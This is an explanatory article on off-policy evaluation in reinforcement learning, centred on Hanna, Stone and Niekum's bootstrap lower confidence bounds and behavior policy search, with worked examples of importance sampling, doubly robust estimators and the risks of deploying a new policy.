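# Josiah Hanna, Peter Stone and Scott Niekum on evaluating reinforcement learning policies before deployment

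## The problem of judging a policy before it runs, and the methods available by 2016

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. The program learns a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Off-policy evaluation uses data collected under one policy to estimate how well a different policy would perform. It matters wherever running a bad policy could cause harm or lose money. Examples in the literature include online advertising, medical treatment, teaching software and robotics.

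In *Bootstrapping with Models*, Hanna, Stone and Niekum (2016) use the example of a manufacturing robot, where a poor policy may slow production or, in the worst case, damage the robot or harm the people working around it. Suppose the factory has logs from an acceptable policy it already runs, and an engineer has trained a replacement. The engineer wants to judge the replacement from the logs alone. A high predicted score isn't enough, because the prediction may be wrong. The three researchers therefore want a lower confidence bound, a figure that lies below the policy's true performance with a chosen probability, such as 95%.

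All three worked at the University of Texas at Austin at the time. Josiah Hanna was Peter Stone's doctoral student there from 2014 to 2019. According to his curriculum vitae, he then held a postdoc in Edinburgh and has been on the faculty of the University of Wisconsin–Madison since August 2021. Hanna says he aims to make reinforcement learning effective with limited interaction with the task. Stone is still at UT Austin and also works at Sony AI. Scott Niekum taught at UT Austin from 2015 to 2022 and now directs a robotics laboratory in Massachusetts, according to his UMass Amherst profile. In his Future of Life Institute profile, he argues that after-the-fact fixes probably won't solve every safety problem in AI, and that designers should address many of these problems while designing a system.

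The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, also funded Stone's laboratory. *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy* (Hanna, Niekum and Stone, 2019) lists "FLI (RFP2-000)" among the laboratory's supporters. The code most likely refers to the institute's second grant round, in which Stone was listed for $200,000 (Conn, 2018, *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust*). The abstract for that project, in the institute's *2018 AGI Safety Grant Program*, describes agents that learn human morality from the negative feedback of human teammates and does not mention off-policy evaluation.

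### States, policies and returns

The usual setting is a Markov decision process. At each step the agent observes a state s (for the robot, perhaps the angles of its joints and the position of the part in front of it), takes an action a and receives a reward r. The environment then moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′|s,a), which depends only on the current state and action and is unknown in most real tasks.

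One run from start to finish produces a trajectory, the sequence of states, actions and rewards along the way. Its return is the sum of the rewards, usually with later ones discounted:

g = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. Two runs of the same policy can give different returns, since chance enters through the starting state, the policy's own choices and the environment's response. A policy's value is its expected return, the average over infinitely many runs.

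On-policy evaluation estimates a policy's value directly, by running the policy many times and averaging the returns. Off-policy evaluation estimates the value of one policy, the evaluation policy, without running it, using data collected by another, the behavior policy. Below, e(a|s) and b(a|s) are the probabilities that the evaluation and behavior policies, respectively, assign to action a in state s.

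Researchers mostly judge an estimator by its mean squared error, the expected squared difference between the estimate and the true value. This equals the estimator's variance plus the square of its bias, so a slightly biased estimator can have a lower error than an unbiased one with high variance.

### Importance sampling

The oldest method, importance sampling, weights each recorded return by the ratio of its actions' probability under the evaluation policy to their probability under the behavior policy. Statisticians had long used it, and Precup, Sutton and Singh (2000) developed several versions for reinforcement learning in *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*.

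The derivation is short. The probability that the evaluation policy produces a given trajectory h is a product of terms, starting with the probability d(s₁) of the first state:

Pr(h|e) = d(s₁) · e(a₁|s₁) · P(s₂|s₁,a₁) · e(a₂|s₂) · P(s₃|s₂,a₂) · …

For the behavior policy the product is the same with b in place of e. The value we want is the sum, over all possible trajectories, of Pr(h|e) · g(h). Multiply and divide each term by Pr(h|b) and the sum becomes an average over trajectories from the behavior policy, with each return multiplied by Pr(h|e)/Pr(h|b). In that ratio the starting probability d and every transition probability P appear once above the line and once below, so they cancel. What remains is the importance weight:

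w(h) = e(a₁|s₁)/b(a₁|s₁) × e(a₂|s₂)/b(a₂|s₂) × …

The weight w(h) contains only probabilities that policies assign to actions, so the engineer can compute it without knowing the robot's physics. Ordinary importance sampling takes the plain average of w(h) · g(h) over the recorded trajectories.

For example, suppose a task has one step and two actions, A with a reward of 1 and B with a reward of 0. The evaluation policy picks A with probability 0.9, while the behavior policy picks it with probability 0.5. A therefore appears in about half the runs in the data, and each of those runs gets a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. The weighted average is about 0.5 × 1.8 × 1 = 0.9, which matches the evaluation policy's expected reward.

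The argument requires the behavior policy to have some chance of taking any action that the evaluation policy might take in the same state. Otherwise the logs omit part of what the new policy would do, and reweighting can't recover it. Thomas and Brunskill (2016), in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this typically rules out data from deterministic behavior policies, which always take the same action in a given state. This is a problem in industry, where people often want a controller that behaves the same way every time. The formula also requires knowing the probabilities b(a|s). Hanna, Stone and Niekum give the example of a hospital's records of treatments and outcomes, which don't contain the probabilities behind the doctors' choices.

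### What happens over long runs

Because the weights multiply at each step, they can become extreme over long runs. With the same two probabilities, 0.9 and 0.5, and a run of 20 steps, a trajectory that takes the favored action every time has a weight of 1.8 to the 20th power, about 127,000. The behavior policy produces such a trajectory about once in a million runs, while the evaluation policy produces it in 12% of runs. A typical run of the behavior policy takes the favored action ten times and has a weight of about 0.00004.

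The average weight is still exactly 1, but the average squared weight is 1.64 at each step (half of 1.8² plus half of 0.2²), and over 20 steps that becomes 1.64 to the 20th power, about 19,800. If every run returns exactly 1, the correct estimate is 1 and all the error comes from the weights. Ordinary importance sampling would then need about two million runs to bring the standard error down to 0.1. With 10 steps instead of 20, it would need about 14,000.

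Another way to see it is to ask how many of the logged runs look like anything the new policy would do. About 96% of the evaluation policy's runs take the favored action at least 16 times out of 20. Six in a thousand of the behavior policy's runs do. A data set of a thousand trajectories therefore rests on a handful of them, and it will usually miss the very heaviest. This is why an estimator that is right on average can be too low most of the time: now and then a huge weight turns up and makes good the difference. (A gap between the two policies isn't always a handicap, since a well-chosen data collector can even beat running the evaluation policy itself.)

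### Taming the variance

Per-decision importance sampling multiplies each reward only by the ratios up to that reward's time step, because a reward cannot depend on actions the agent has not yet taken. The estimate stays unbiased and its variance generally falls, although rewards near the end of a long run are still multiplied by nearly all the ratios.

Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights, whereas the ordinary version divides by the number of trajectories. This keeps the estimate from exceeding the largest return in the data and reduces variance considerably, but it biases the estimate toward the behavior policy's value. With a single trajectory, the weight is divided by itself and becomes 1, so the estimate is just the return the behavior policy earned. As data accumulate, the estimate moves toward the new policy's value, and in the limit it is correct. The bias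 is a hazard for an engineer with few logs, because the estimate will overstate the value of a new policy that is worse than the old one.

Another method avoids weights by fitting a model of the environment to the data and running the new policy in that model. This gives low variance, but Jiang and Li (2015) object in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* that the model's bias is generally hard to measure from the data, which makes the estimate less credible when someone intends to rely on it.

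Their doubly robust estimator combines the two approaches. It starts from the model's prediction and uses importance sampling only to correct the model's errors. For a single step the estimate from one run is

(predicted value of the state) + w · (actual reward − predicted reward)

In the earlier task, A gives a reward of 1 and B gives 0. If a model predicts 0.95 for A and 0 for B, the predicted value of the state under the evaluation policy is 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. The doubly robust estimate is then 0.855 + 1.8 × 0.05 = 0.945 for a run that took A and 0.855 for a run that took B. Ordinary importance sampling gives 1.8 and 0 for the same runs. Both methods average to 0.9, but the doubly robust estimates hardly vary. For longer tasks, Jiang and Li apply the same correction at every step, working backward from the end of the run and adding the estimate for the rest of the trajectory to the reward.

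The estimate is unbiased even if the model is poor, as long as the model is built from data separate from the trajectories being evaluated. If the model predicts zero everywhere, the method reduces to per-decision importance sampling. A good model removes the variance that comes from the choice of actions, but if the environment is very random, the variance remains large even with perfect value predictions. Jiang and Li proved that in certain settings no unbiased estimator can achieve lower variance.

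Thomas and Brunskill rewrote the estimator in a non-recursive form that does not need a known, finite run length, then normalized its weights as in weighted importance sampling. This weighted doubly robust estimator introduces a little bias but further reduces variance. They then combined it with a purely model-based estimate, and in their simulations the combination often had a mean squared error orders of magnitude below that of earlier methods.

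### From estimates to guarantees

None of these estimators says how far off it might be. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, set out to supply a lower bound that holds with a chosen probability. Their starting point was the concentration inequality, a theorem that limits how far the average of independent samples can stray from the true mean. The best-known one, Hoeffding's, subtracts from the sample average the quantity

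M · √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

where n is the number of samples, δ the permitted chance of error and M the largest value a sample could possibly take. With importance-weighted returns, M is ruinous. On a 20-step version of mountain car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill, the largest possible weighted return was above a billion. The largest that actually occurred in 100,000 trajectories was about 316, and the average was 0.191.

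Their remedy was to reduce every weighted return above a threshold to that threshold. With returns rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, no weighted return is negative, so trimming can only lower the mean, and a lower bound on the trimmed mean is also a valid lower bound on the policy's value. The threshold replaces M. They used a twentieth of the data to choose it and the rest to compute the bound. On the mountain-car data, where the true value must lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gave a 95% lower bound of about minus 5.8 million, while the trimmed version gave 0.154.

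That is a striking improvement, but the method still needed a lot of data. The paper's other test was an advertising simulator built from the records of a Fortune 50 company's website, again with 20 steps per user. The existing policy earned about 0.0765 clicks per user and the new one about 0.086. The method needed two million trajectories to certify with 95% confidence that the new policy was better, and the certified figure was then only 0.077. Five million trajectories raised it to 0.0803. This is a hard case because clicks are rare and close to random. The website had hundreds of thousands of visitors a day, but a robot that took one minute per run would need almost four years without a break to complete two million runs.

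Within months, the same team compared the exact bound with two approximate alternatives in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015). These were Student's t-test, which treats the average weighted return as normally distributed, and the bootstrap, which resamples the data set to see how much the estimate varies. They called a method "semi-safe" if its guarantee depends on an assumption that is false but reasonable. To check how the false assumptions affected error rates, they drew samples from a distribution with a long upper tail, like that of weighted returns, and computed 95% lower bounds 100,000 times. The exact bound was never wrong, a sign that it was much looser than necessary. The bootstrap was wrong about 5% of the time, as intended, for sample sizes from 20 to 2,000.

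In mountain car, the exact method could certify a better policy from 900 trajectories, or 400 with cross-validation to prevent overfitting. Bootstrap versions that gathered data in stages did so with as few as 50. Hanna and colleagues put the overall reduction in data at about an order of magnitude. The rate of wrongly approved policies was under 0.6% in mountain car and zero in the other two domains, compared with the 5% allowed. These low rates are limited evidence of safety, because a search that mostly finds real improvements has few chances to approve a bad policy.

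Testing policies repeatedly increases the risk of approving a bad one. "High Confidence Policy Improvement" (ICML 2015) stated that the chance of approving at least one bad policy over k rounds was at most 2δ, however large k was, where δ is the error rate allowed in each round. Thomas (2017) corrected this bound to kδ in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*. With δ at 5%, the bound reaches 50% after ten rounds.

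The bootstrap reduced the data requirement for robotics from an impractical amount to one that was only difficult to collect. But both the exact and approximate bounds were still computed from importance-weighted returns, and resampling cannot supply the rare, heavily weighted runs that a small data set lacks.

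## Lower confidence bounds from resampled data and learned models, from 2016

Hanna, Stone and Niekum kept the bootstrap but changed the estimator used with it. *Bootstrapping with Models*, a 2016 preprint published at a conference in 2017, combines resampling with a model of the environment learned from logged data. The resulting bound lacks the strict guarantee of a concentration inequality, but it needs far less data to be useful.

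### The procedure

Suppose the factory has 100 logged runs. The procedure draws 100 runs from that set at random, with replacement, so some runs appear two or three times and about 37 don't appear at all. It then estimates the new policy's value from the resampled set. It repeats this 2,000 times and takes the 100th smallest estimate (5% of 2,000) as the 95% lower bound. If the estimate depends heavily on a few runs, it will vary widely between resamples, and the lower bound will be far below the median estimate.

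The middle step works with any off-policy estimator, and the paper proposes two. MB-Bootstrap (MB for "model-based") fits a model of the environment to each resampled set, simulates the new policy in that model and averages the returns. It needs no importance weights, so it avoids the very high variance they can cause in long runs. WDR-Bootstrap uses Thomas and Brunskill's weighted doubly robust estimator, which uses a model only to reduce the variance of a weighted importance sampling estimate. Computing a new model's predictions for every resample would be slow, so for WDR-Bootstrap the researchers fitted one model to all the data and reused it.

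### Errors that resampling cannot reveal

Resampling can't reveal an error that all 2,000 estimates share, and a learned model can introduce such an error in two ways.

A learned model can be wrong because data are missing or because the model class is wrong. If the logs contain no example of some action in some state, the engineer has to assume what would happen. A pessimistic assumption keeps the bound low, and the problem shrinks as new data fill the gaps. If the model class is wrong, as when straight lines are fitted to curved dynamics, the estimate converges to a wrong value as the factory records more runs, and the bootstrap interval around that value keeps narrowing. WDR-Bootstrap avoids this in the long run because its weights correct the model's errors.

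The paper also derives a limit on the model's bias. For runs of L steps with rewards between 0 and r_max,

|model's estimate − true value| ≤ 2√2 · L · r_max · √D

D = E_b[ w(h) · log( Pr(h|e) / Pr_model(h|e) ) ]

Here E_b is the average over runs of the behavior policy, w(h) is the importance weight, and Pr(h|e) and Pr_model(h|e) are the probabilities that the new policy produces run h in reality and in the model. D is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It is defined as an average over the new policy's runs, which haven't been collected yet, and the importance weight converts it into an average over the logged runs.

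The bias is small if the model is accurate in the situations that the new policy would encounter. An engineer can check this roughly by holding back some of the logs, measuring the model's prediction errors on them and weighting those errors by w(h).

Subtracting the theorem's limit from the bootstrap bound would remove the risk of bias, but it would also lose most of what the model had gained, because the real bias may be far smaller than the limit. The limit is large because it includes the factor L · r_max, the largest return possible, to allow for the case in which every error in the model's probabilities turns the worst possible run into the best. For runs of 100 steps with rewards of up to 1, a model so good that D is 0.01, or 0.0001 per step, still has a limit of 28 points out of a possible 100. D would have to be about 0.00001 to bring the limit down to one point.

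### The two experiments

The researchers tested their bounds on two simulated tasks, where they could find the true value by running the new policy a million times.

In Mountain Car, the logs came from a policy that chose actions at random, while the new policy reached the goal in about 35 steps. The researchers generated 400 data sets of each size and computed every bound on each. Their model was a table of observed transitions, and when the logs had no example of an action, the model left the car in place. The bounds from both new methods approached the true value with less data than those from methods that used importance sampling alone, and the two new methods' average bounds were about equal. But on small data sets, a weighted form of per-decision importance sampling gave a tighter bound than MB-Bootstrap, because leaving the car in place made the new policy look worse than it was. Error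 rates were mostly well under the permitted 5%, but with only two trajectories any of the methods could exceed it.

In CliffWorld, a point mass steers between cliffs toward a goal. The researchers used 100 data sets of each size, logged with a noisier version of the new policy. The true dynamics were linear with random noise. The researchers fitted linear regression models, which can represent those dynamics, and polynomial regression models with squared and cubed terms but no linear term, which can't.

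With the wrong model, MB-Bootstrap quickly converged to a bound that was too loose, and more data didn't help. The bound was too low rather than too high only by luck. A different wrong model could make it converge to a bound that is too high, and the factory would then approve bad policies with growing confidence. The wrong model also hurt WDR-Bootstrap, whose bound on smaller data sets was looser than that of weighted importance sampling with no model. Error rates were close to 5%, although 100 repetitions can't reliably distinguish 5% from 8%.

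The scale of the rewards affected safety. Mountain Car gives −1 per step, so every return is negative, and most importance weights are close to zero. Ordinary importance sampling therefore tends to give an estimate near zero, which is better than any policy could achieve. After preliminary tests produced overconfident bounds, the researchers rescaled returns to between 0 and 1, so that weights near zero would tend to make the estimate too low.

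### Semi-safe bounds and the choice of method

The bootstrap does not guarantee the intended 5% error rate. It assumes that the logged runs are representative of all the runs the factory might have logged, which may be false for any finite set. Hanna and colleagues therefore adopt the term "semi-safe" from Thomas's team. They defend the bootstrap by noting that medical researchers accept it for high-risk predictions and that it has a good record in practice.

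Their advice depends on what the engineer knows:

| Situation | Method | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The model predicts held-back data well | MB-Bootstrap | Needs the least data |
| Model quality is unknown, or the task is hard to model | WDR-Bootstrap | Model bias disappears as data accumulate |
| Model error is high | Bootstrap with ordinary or per-decision importance sampling, on rescaled returns | Tends to err on the low side |
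| Safety needs a strict guarantee and data are plentiful | Concentration inequality | The bound is exact |
| The new policy is deterministic | MB-Bootstrap | A run's weight drops to zero at the first action the new policy would not take |
| The behavior policy is unknown | MB-Bootstrap | The engineer can't compute the weights |

The recommendation of WDR-Bootstrap for doubtful models sits awkwardly with CliffWorld, where a bad model made it worse than using no model.

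### When the bootstrap is valid

The paper did not prove that the bootstrap works for model-based estimates, which depend on the data in a complicated way. Kostrikov and Nachum (2020) addressed this gap in *Statistical Bootstrapping for Uncertainty Estimation in Off-Policy Evaluation*. They proved that the intervals become correct as data accumulate, provided that every state and action the new policy visits has at least some fixed minimum probability in the data. This requirement is mild with a few dozen states but almost never holds with continuous states or actions, as on a robot. The difficulty comes from actions that are rare in the data. If one resample contains a single example of some action and the next contains none, the model relies on that example in the first case and falls back on a default in the second, so the estimate jumps.

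With little data the intervals are also too narrow. With a single data point, every resample is identical and the interval has zero width. On Frozen Lake, a small grid task, Kostrikov and Nachum computed intervals for 200 data sets of each size and found that they missed the true value far too often when a data set had fewer than 50 episodes. Adding copies of the data with rewards shifted slightly up and down widened the intervals and largely fixed the problem.

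To address poor coverage, they proposed regularization, which pulls the model's predictions toward a default so that no single example can change them abruptly. On simulated robots, some intervals computed without regularization were so far off that they fell outside the plots. Regularization improved the intervals greatly, but it also introduced bias that caused some to miss the true value. A doubly robust bootstrap did worse than importance sampling on these tasks, which is another reason to be cautious about WDR-Bootstrap when the model is doubtful.

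Hanna's team resampled whole runs in the 2016 paper, whereas its critics Kostrikov and Nachum resampled individual transitions. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* that experiments by Hao and co-workers in 2021 favored whole runs, because the steps within a run depend on one another.

Wang and colleagues have now proved that the coverage of intervals from a model-based bootstrap approaches the intended level as data accumulate. They fit one model to the logs, generate many artificial data sets from it and re-estimate the policy's value on each, which lets them use fragments of runs as well as complete ones. The proof applies only to tasks with finitely many states and actions and a fixed maximum length, so the bootstrap's error rate for a robot with continuous joint angles and a few hundred runs still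 has to be checked by experiment. *PERRY* (2025) offers two other ways to build intervals, using a mixture of real and synthetic data.

### The gap to robotics

In a 2024 talk, *Scaling Offline Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Agents through Abstraction*, Hanna said that the best current offline evaluation methods "fall short of their promise" and often fail in real settings without large data sets. His abstract cites benchmarks that show a "substantial gap" between these methods and domains such as robotics. He attributes the problem to the methods correcting for every difference between the old policy and the new one, including those that do not affect performance.

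Pavse and Hanna (2022), in *Scaling Marginalized Importance Sampling to High-Dimensional State-Spaces via State Abstraction*, illustrate this with a simulated ant-like robot in a U-shaped maze. The robot's state has 29 numbers, including limb angles, but the reward depends only on its two coordinates. Two policies will rarely put the limbs in the same positions, yet any successful policy must follow roughly the same path. Their method merges states that differ only in irrelevant ways, then weights each logged state and action by the ratio of how often the new policy would visit it to how often the data-collecting policy did. In a toy example, merging two interchangeable states with ratios of about 0 and 100 gives a ratio of 1. Pavse and Hanna proved that merging never increases the variance of these ratios.

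The merged states must give the same rewards. The ratios can be estimated without bias only if those states also lead to the same merged states next and the new policy acts identically in them. That last condition is doubtful for the ant, since a walking robot has to respond to the position of its legs. Pavse and Hanna concede that the conditions are hard to verify, but their estimates were accurate even on tasks where the conditions may fail.

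In *Stable Offline Value Function Learning with Bisimulation-based Representations* (2024), Pavse, Chen and colleagues used data to learn similar representations for states that bring similar rewards and lead to similar states under the new policy. This made evaluation more stable and accurate on 10 of 13 data sets.

In November 2026, Deng and Hanna (2026) extended the approach to policies built from skills, such as walking to a corner, each of which runs until it ends. *Intra-Option Fitted Q-Evaluation* shows that if a standard method treats such a policy as choosing a new skill at every step, it evaluates a different policy, and more data cannot remove the resulting error. Keeping track of the active skill does remove it. On simulated maze and manipulation tasks, the better version of their method had a much lower error than importance sampling. The method doesn't provide lower bounds,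 however, so an engineer would still need a valid way to determine how far off its estimates might be.

### The decision to deploy

A factory usually evaluates a new policy to decide whether it should replace the old one. With few logs, the weighted estimators are biased toward the old policy's value, but this bias does no harm when the two policies are compared. Suppose the old policy is worth 50 and the new one 30, and the bias raises the lower bound on the new policy to 40. The factory would wrongly accept the new policy if it required a value of at least 35, but would correctly keep the old one if it required an improvement, since 40 is still below 50. The bias pulls the estimate toward 50 but not past it, though random error can still push it past.

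*Conservative Evaluation of Offline Policy Learning* (Abdelwahed, Hanna and Taylor, 2024) built a deployment rule on this comparison. In each round, the system receives new logs and splits them into a training set and a test set. It improves the new policy using all the training data so far, then computes a 95% bootstrap lower bound on its return from that round's test set. If the bound exceeds the average return in the logs, the system deploys the policy. Otherwise it requests more logs. The rule treats the old policy's average as exact, and a stricter test would allow for error in that figure too. An earlier version of the paper, *Safe Evaluation For Offline Learning* (Radi, Hanna and colleagues, 2022), had Stone as a co-author and covered only Mountain Car.

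In Mountain Car, each round supplied 300 runs, 20 for training and 280 for testing. With Double DQN as the learning algorithm, the model-based and doubly robust bounds identified a better policy by the fourth round, after 1,200 runs, but weighted importance sampling never did. Its bound was off by 49 points on average, compared with 8 for the model-based bound and 6 for the doubly robust one. Double DQN isn't designed to keep the new policy close to the old one, and the further apart the policies are, the less the weights can correct for the difference. When the learner only imitated the logged runs, the error of weighted importance sampling fell to 29.

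The researchers then applied the method to the records of 19,418 intensive-care patients with sepsis. The policy chose among 25 combinations of fluids and blood-pressure drugs, with a reward of +1 if the patient survived and −1 if the patient died. With weighted importance sampling, the new policy's average estimate was slightly above the clinicians' result, but its lower bound stayed below it. The model-based bound showed no improvement, probably because the model could not capture the patients' complex dynamics. The doubly robust bound rose during training and, by the paper's account, ended above the clinicians' result. The decision to deploy therefore depends on which estimator is used, and there is no simulator for checking which one is right.

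Repeated testing adds to the doubt. The researchers had too few patients for a fresh test set each time, so they ran all 20 checks on the same ones, a problem they acknowledge. Even with fresh data, the risk of approving a bad policy would grow with every round, because the loop stops as soon as a policy passes. Abdelwahed and colleagues suggest applying the 5% error rate to the last round only, which does not prevent this. *SNPL* (2025) addresses the related problem of choosing among many candidates. It reduces the number of candidates in a way that limits the distortion from selection, computes lower bounds that hold jointly for the remaining policies and keeps the existing policy if none passes.

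The same kind of rule now appears in applied work. *Hi-CoLA* (2026), on bus services with flexible routes, trains a policy to maximize its own lower bound and uses that bound as a "deploy-or-not certificate" against a baseline. The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that a narrow interval centered above the old policy's value suggests safe deployment. This is sound only if the interval is valid, and a bootstrap interval can be narrow because there are too few data.

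A valid bound on expected return does not bound the worst case. A new robot policy that earns 100 on 99 runs and −500 on the hundredth averages 94, which is more than an old policy that earns 90 every time. If the −500 stands for an injured worker, the factory's managers would not want to switch to the new policy. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) reports a case in which even an ideal policy went over its cost limit in a quarter of episodes, because the safety criterion applied only to the average cost. Rare accidents can also be missing from the data. If one in a thousand logged runs has an accident, a test set of 280 runs has a 76% chance of containing none, and resampling that set can't add any.

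The bound also covers only what the reward function measures. In the sepsis data, a death counted only if it occurred within 48 hours of the last observation. A treatment policy would not score lower for leaving patients with lasting organ damage or for delaying their deaths until the third day.

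## Choosing which policy collects the data, from 2017

The bootstrap methods use existing logs, but sometimes an engineer can still run trials. In *Data-Efficient Policy Evaluation Through Behavior Policy Search*, Hanna, Thomas and colleagues (2017) showed that, for a fixed number of runs, collecting data with a well-chosen different policy is often more accurate than the obvious choice, on-policy evaluation, in which the new policy collects the data. Corrected with importance weights, the different policy's data can give an unbiased estimate with a lower mean squared error.

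Importance sampling's reputation for high variance comes from its use on logs collected for other purposes. Statisticians originally used the method to reduce variance, by sampling more often the rare cases that contribute most to an average.

### A two-armed example

The longer journal version, which Hanna, Chandak and colleagues (2024) published under the same title, includes an example with one step and two actions, or arms. The first arm gives a reward of 100 and the second gives a reward of 1. The evaluation policy picks the first arm 10% of the time, so its value is 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 1 = 10.9.

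Suppose the behavior policy picks the first arm with probability q. The weighted return of a run is then 10/q for the first arm and 0.9/(1 − q) for the second, and its variance is

100/q + 0.81/(1 − q) − 118.81

| q | Weighted return, first arm | Weighted return, second arm | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (on-policy) | 100 | 1 | 882 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 1.8 | 83 |
| 0.917 | 10.9 | 10.9 | 0 |
| 0.999 | 10.01 | 900 | 791 |

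Running the evaluation policy itself is the worst choice in the table. At q = 0.917, which Hanna and colleagues give as the optimum, the weights shrink the return of 100 and enlarge the return of 1 until both equal the true value, so a single run gives the exact answer. At q = 0.999, the second arm rarely appears, but its weighted return is 900 when it does, and the variance is nearly as high as under the evaluation policy.

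The best q also depends on the estimator. In simulations with 50 pulls per data set, the error of weighted importance sampling rose once q passed 0.5, while that of ordinary importance sampling kept falling. At q = 0.917, the weighted version divides by a sum that depends mostly on how often the second arm is pulled. If it is pulled twice in 50 pulls, the estimate is about 20; if eight times, about 6. A behavior policy designed for ordinary importance sampling is therefore a poor choice for an engineer who prefers the weighted version for its low variance on typical logs.

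For longer tasks, the ideal behavior policy would produce each trajectory with probability proportional to Pr(h|e) · |g(h)|, its probability under the evaluation policy times the size of its return. If the environment is deterministic and all returns are positive, this brings the variance to zero. But writing that policy down requires knowing the returns in advance, and there may be no policy of the kind the engineer is using that produces exactly those probabilities.

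### Searching for the behavior policy

Hanna and colleagues therefore proposed searching step by step for a better policy to collect the data, a problem they named behavior policy search. The inputs are an evaluation policy, an unbiased estimator and a starting behavior policy, which in their work is the evaluation policy. A solution is any behavior policy that gives the estimator a lower mean squared error than on-policy data would. The first batch of data comes from running the new policy, so the method suits an engineer who can run trials and wants fewer of them, but can't help one who must not run the new policy at all.

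Their algorithm, Behavior Policy Gradient (BPG, or BPG-V in the journal version), adjusts the behavior policy's parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network, in the direction that lowers the variance. Ordinary importance sampling is unbiased, so its mean squared error equals its variance. For a single run that is

Var = Σ Pr(h|b) · w(h)² · g(h)² − v²

where the sum covers all possible trajectories and v is the evaluation policy's value. Because w(h) = Pr(h|e)/Pr(h|b), one factor cancels:

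Var = Σ Pr(h|e)² · g(h)² / Pr(h|b) − v²

Only Pr(h|b) depends on θ. The derivative of 1/Pr(h|b) is −1/Pr(h|b) times the derivative of log Pr(h|b), and that logarithm is a sum of terms for the environment, which θ does not affect, and terms log b(a|s) for the actions. The gradient is therefore

∂Var/∂θ = −E_b[ (w(h) · g(h))² · Σ ∂ log b(a|s)/∂θ ]

where the inner sum covers the steps of the run. The unknown value v and the transition probabilities have dropped out, so the algorithm can estimate the gradient from the runs alone.

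In each round, BPG collects a batch of perhaps 100 runs with the current behavior policy and computes each run's weighted return. It then raises the log-probability of the actions in each run in proportion to the square of that run's weighted return. The final estimate averages the weighted returns from all rounds, each calculated using the behavior policy that produced the run, so the runs used to improve the behavior policy also contribute to the estimate.

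The update has the same form as REINFORCE, a classic algorithm for training policies, which raises the probability of actions in proportion to the return that followed. BPG replaces the return with the squared weighted return. It therefore raises a run's probability strongly if the return is large, whether positive or negative, or if the behavior policy produces the run too rarely compared with the evaluation policy. As the run becomes more common, its weight falls and the increases get smaller. In the two-armed task, the gradient raises q from 0.1 and lowers it above 0.917. At q = 0.999, however, the correction comes from an arm that appears once in a thousand runs, so an overly large step can take a long time to undo.

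The journal version adds a second algorithm, BPG-KL, which minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the ideal distribution of trajectories and the one the behavior policy produces. In practice, it uses the absolute value of the weighted return, where BPG-V uses the square. If two equally likely runs have returns of 10 and 20, BPG-V gives the second run four times as much emphasis as the first, and BPG-KL gives it twice as much. A policy can be close to the ideal by this measure without having low variance, but the two algorithms performed about equally well in the experiments.

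Each round's behavior policy depends on earlier runs, so the runs are not independent. Hanna and colleagues prove that the final estimate is still unbiased, because the weighted return averages to the true value under whichever behavior policy the earlier runs led to. They also prove that the estimate is consistent, meaning it converges to the true value as runs accumulate. Both results assume that the weights have an upper limit.

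A further theorem covers linear-softmax policies, which score each action with a linear function of the state's features and turn the scores into probabilities. For these policies the variance is a convex function of θ, so the search can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't also the global one. With suitably shrinking steps, BPG-V converges to the lowest-variance policy of this type. If the evaluation policy is also linear-softmax, its variance is at least as high. The theorem does not extend to neural networks, and even for linear-softmax policies a badly chosen step can raise the variance before the search converges.

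### The experiments

The main test used a 4 × 4 grid in which an agent walks to a square worth 10 points, and a square worth −10 lies in between. The researchers evaluated two policies, one from early in training, whose returns varied widely, and one fully trained. After 1,000 rounds of 100 runs, they collected 100 new runs with the final behavior policy and compared the resulting error with the error from 100 on-policy runs.

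| Reduction in mean squared error | Partly trained policy | Fully trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| BPG, 2017 | 85.48% | 31.02% |
| BPG-V, 2024 | 73.52% | 64.6% |
| BPG-KL, 2024 | 77.78% | 46.28% |

An 85% reduction is equivalent to using about seven times as many runs, but these figures exclude the 100,000 runs used in the search. When Hanna and colleagues counted every run, the error for the partly trained policy was still up to ten times lower than with on-policy evaluation, while the improvement for the fully trained one was more marginal. When they limited the total to 1,000 runs, the search matched or beat on-policy evaluation for most batch sizes, but did worse when it changed the policy after every run.

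BPG also reduced error faster than on-policy evaluation on simulated control tasks with neural network policies. In 2017 the gain was large for swinging up a pole on a cart and much smaller for Acrobot, a two-link pendulum. The journal version added a pole-balancing task and a hopping robot, with similar results. These searches ran for 200 rounds of 500 runs each, which is practical in a simulator but not on most physical robots.

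A variant called DR-BPG searches for a behavior policy suited to the doubly robust estimator. On a 10 × 10 grid with random slips, the researchers built a model from the first ten rounds and then kept it fixed. The final behavior policy gave an error 56.9% lower than on-policy data with the same model. When they kept updating the model, the advantage was no longer statistically significant. BPG without a model did much worse than either, so on this task the model mattered more than the choice of behavior policy.

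To see where the gains came from, the researchers changed the first grid so that moving up from the start ended the run with a reward of 50, and varied how often the evaluation policy moved up. BPG helped most when this move was rare, because it made the behavior policy move up more often. As the evaluation policy's probability of moving up approached 1, almost no variance was left to remove.

The method offers little when the evaluation policy is deterministic. In a set of small random tasks, it also offered little when the policy was close to uniform or when all actions brought similar rewards. It can still help with a uniform policy, though. If the evaluation policy in the two-armed task picked each arm half the time, a behavior policy with q = 0.99 would bring the variance to zero. Variance from the environment is a firmer limit. Hanna and colleagues cite a version of mountain car in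 which a random event, unrelated to the car's actions, multiplies rewards by 1,000, and no behavior policy can reduce the variance from that event.

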